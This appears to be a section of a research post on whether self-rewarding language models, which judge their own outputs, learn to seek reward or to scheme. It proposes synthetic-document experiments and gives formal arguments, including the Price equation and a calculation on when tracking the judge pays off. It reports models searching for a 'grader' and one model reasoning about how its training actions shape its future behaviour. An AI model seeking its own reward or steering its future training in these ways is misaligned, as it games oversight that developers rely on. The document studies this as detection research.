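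In their training documents, Højmark and colleagues described only what each party rewards, not how models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate the documents. This separation is impossible when the model judges itself, because the grader's preferences are then part of the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on the documents also changes the weights that do the judging, so a false claim about the judge's preferences may become true.

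A self-rewarded model might not think of itself as its grader. Schoen, another of the researchers, reports that in many environments models reason about and search for a literal "grader", which does not seem to be any human authority. Meinke sometimes prefers the term "score-seeking", because a model may be trying to please an oversight system it only imagines. Before testing such a model, researchers would need to find out what it believes rewards it.

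A variant of the method could work by leaving the judge's taste alone and changing another part of the reward process. In meta-rewarding, for example, the researchers applied a hand-written rule about length after the judge had given its scores. The synthetic documents could describe a rule of that kind:

1. One copy of the model learns that the training software adds a bonus for double quotes after the model has given its verdict, and that users prefer single quotes. The other copy learns the reverse.
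2. Both copies judge stored pairs of programs that differ only in their quotation marks.
3. Both copies write new programs, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotes.
4. The researchers repeat the test on versions from before and after self-rewarding.

If the writing changes but the verdicts do not, the model is following the reward and not its own standards. If both change, the documents have probably altered its standards, so the result is unclear. If neither changes, the researchers still have to confirm that the model recalls the rule while it works. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some environments. Repeating the test on a model trained with a frozen judge would show whether any increase came specifically from self-judging.

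A model could have learned to seek its own approval without learning to seek anyone else's. Replacing the judge with a named outside model in the documents would be simpler, but it could miss this motive because it would test whether the model adapts to that outside model's preferences.

Even a clear result would not separate a reward-on-the-episode seeker from a schemer, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal. The documents could separate the two by describing a feature that earns nothing now but makes the next version's judge more generous. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would ignore this feature, so a model that started using it would be showing concern for later episodes. Models may already think about such effects. In October 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI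 systems for scheming, reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training shape its future behaviour.

### Does training on reward create a desire for it?

Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely without necessarily making reward the model's goal. Højmark and colleagues accept this point. A model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

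Turner's objection applies especially strongly to self-rewarding with DPO. The model receives no score while it writes, and DPO updates it on pairs of finished answers. If the judge prefers numbered lists, training can make the model write more of them without the model reasoning about the judge.

Carlsmith agrees that the training process alone does not establish that a model seeks reward, but gives two reasons to take the hypothesis seriously. A model that aims at reward will tend to earn it. Developers can also detect and penalise many alternative goals. For example, they could put a model that values curiosity in a situation where acting on curiosity lowers its reward.

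That second reason weakens when the model is its own judge. A model that values curiosity may also give curious answers high scores, so curiosity would be rewarded in every situation. Goals other than reward-seeking are then more likely to survive training than under an outside judge, which makes reward-seeking a less natural default.

#### When a trait spreads

Reward-seeking can still spread if it accompanies high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this process with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output by a factor $w$ and then rescales the results, and let $z$ be 1 for outputs with a trait and 0 for the rest. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the trait's share as

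$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

If 10% of a model's outputs include reasoning about the judge, and training makes those outputs 1.2 times as likely relative to the rest, their share rises to $0.12/1.02$, or about 11.8%. The share stays at 10% if such reasoning brings no advantage, and at zero if no output contains it. The paper illustrates both conditions with a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on quality. Traits that went along with quality became more common although they earned no reward themselves, and a trait that appeared in no output stayed absent.

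For a self-judging model, the question is whether reasoning about the judge leads it to write a higher-scoring answer than it would have written otherwise.

#### The case that a changing judge favours reward-seekers

Carlsmith's argument about revised reward processes also applies to a changing judge. A model that works out what the judge currently rewards can adapt when its standards change, while a model with fixed habits loses reward.

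Varied training could have a similar effect. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Presumably, as the number of environments grows, the model gets less practice at a habit suited to only one of them but still practices a general strategy in all of them.

In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at the start. On a log-log plot, the boundary between cases where this reasoning becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is nearly a straight line, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of the reasoning's initial rarity.

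Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. They intend these measurements to provide a common basis for comparing and testing such arguments.

#### The case that a self-judge makes tracking unnecessary

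When the policy and judge share weights, an update that changes what the judge prefers may change what the policy prefers in the same direction. The model would then keep earning reward by writing what it considers good, without reasoning about the judge. Training in varied environments doesn't clearly favour reward-seeking either, because "write what I consider good" works as well in every environment as "write what the judge rewards".

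A simple calculation shows what decides between the two cases. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge reverses a preference between rounds, and $q$ the share of those reversals that the policy's own taste follows automatically. A model that relies on its taste then matches the judge with probability $1 - p(1-q)$. A model that tracks the judge matches it with probability $a$ but pays a cost $c$ for the extra reasoning. Tracking does better when

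$$p\,(1-q) > 1 - a + c.$$

If $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$, the left side must exceed 0.15 for tracking to win. With a separate judge that reverses 30% of its preferences, $q$ is 0 and the left side is 0.30, so tracking wins. If the judge shares weights with the policy and the policy's taste follows 80% of the reversals, the left side is only 0.06 and tracking loses. These numbers are illustrative.

The answer depends on the type of judge. With log-probability rewards, the score is the policy's own preference, so $q$ is 1 and tracking has no advantage. For prompted judges, the disagreement on half of all pairs in Mistral-7B suggests that the two tastes do not automatically move together, which leaves some advantage for tracking, at least in that model. But the original self-rewarding experiment changed its judge only once, between labelling one set of pairs and the next, so a tracking strategy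 had very little time to gain an advantage. The pressure towards tracking should be greater with GRPO and a live judge, or with a co-trained judge that developers update many times.

Sharing weights also makes the classes harder to tell apart. The model can predict the judge more easily because it can use its own taste as a guide. Tracking the judge therefore becomes easier and succeeds more often, but it also produces almost the same answers as simply following that taste, so training would do little to favour either motive over the other.

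Zhong's runs are consistent with the judge's taste changing along with the policy. All 60 began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one praised its own answer as a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". If self-judging strongly favoured one general reward-seeking strategy, we would expect the runs to resemble one another more. However, Zhong describes the work as a toy project with a very small model, and a reward-seeking model could still adopt any persona that its own judge scored highly.
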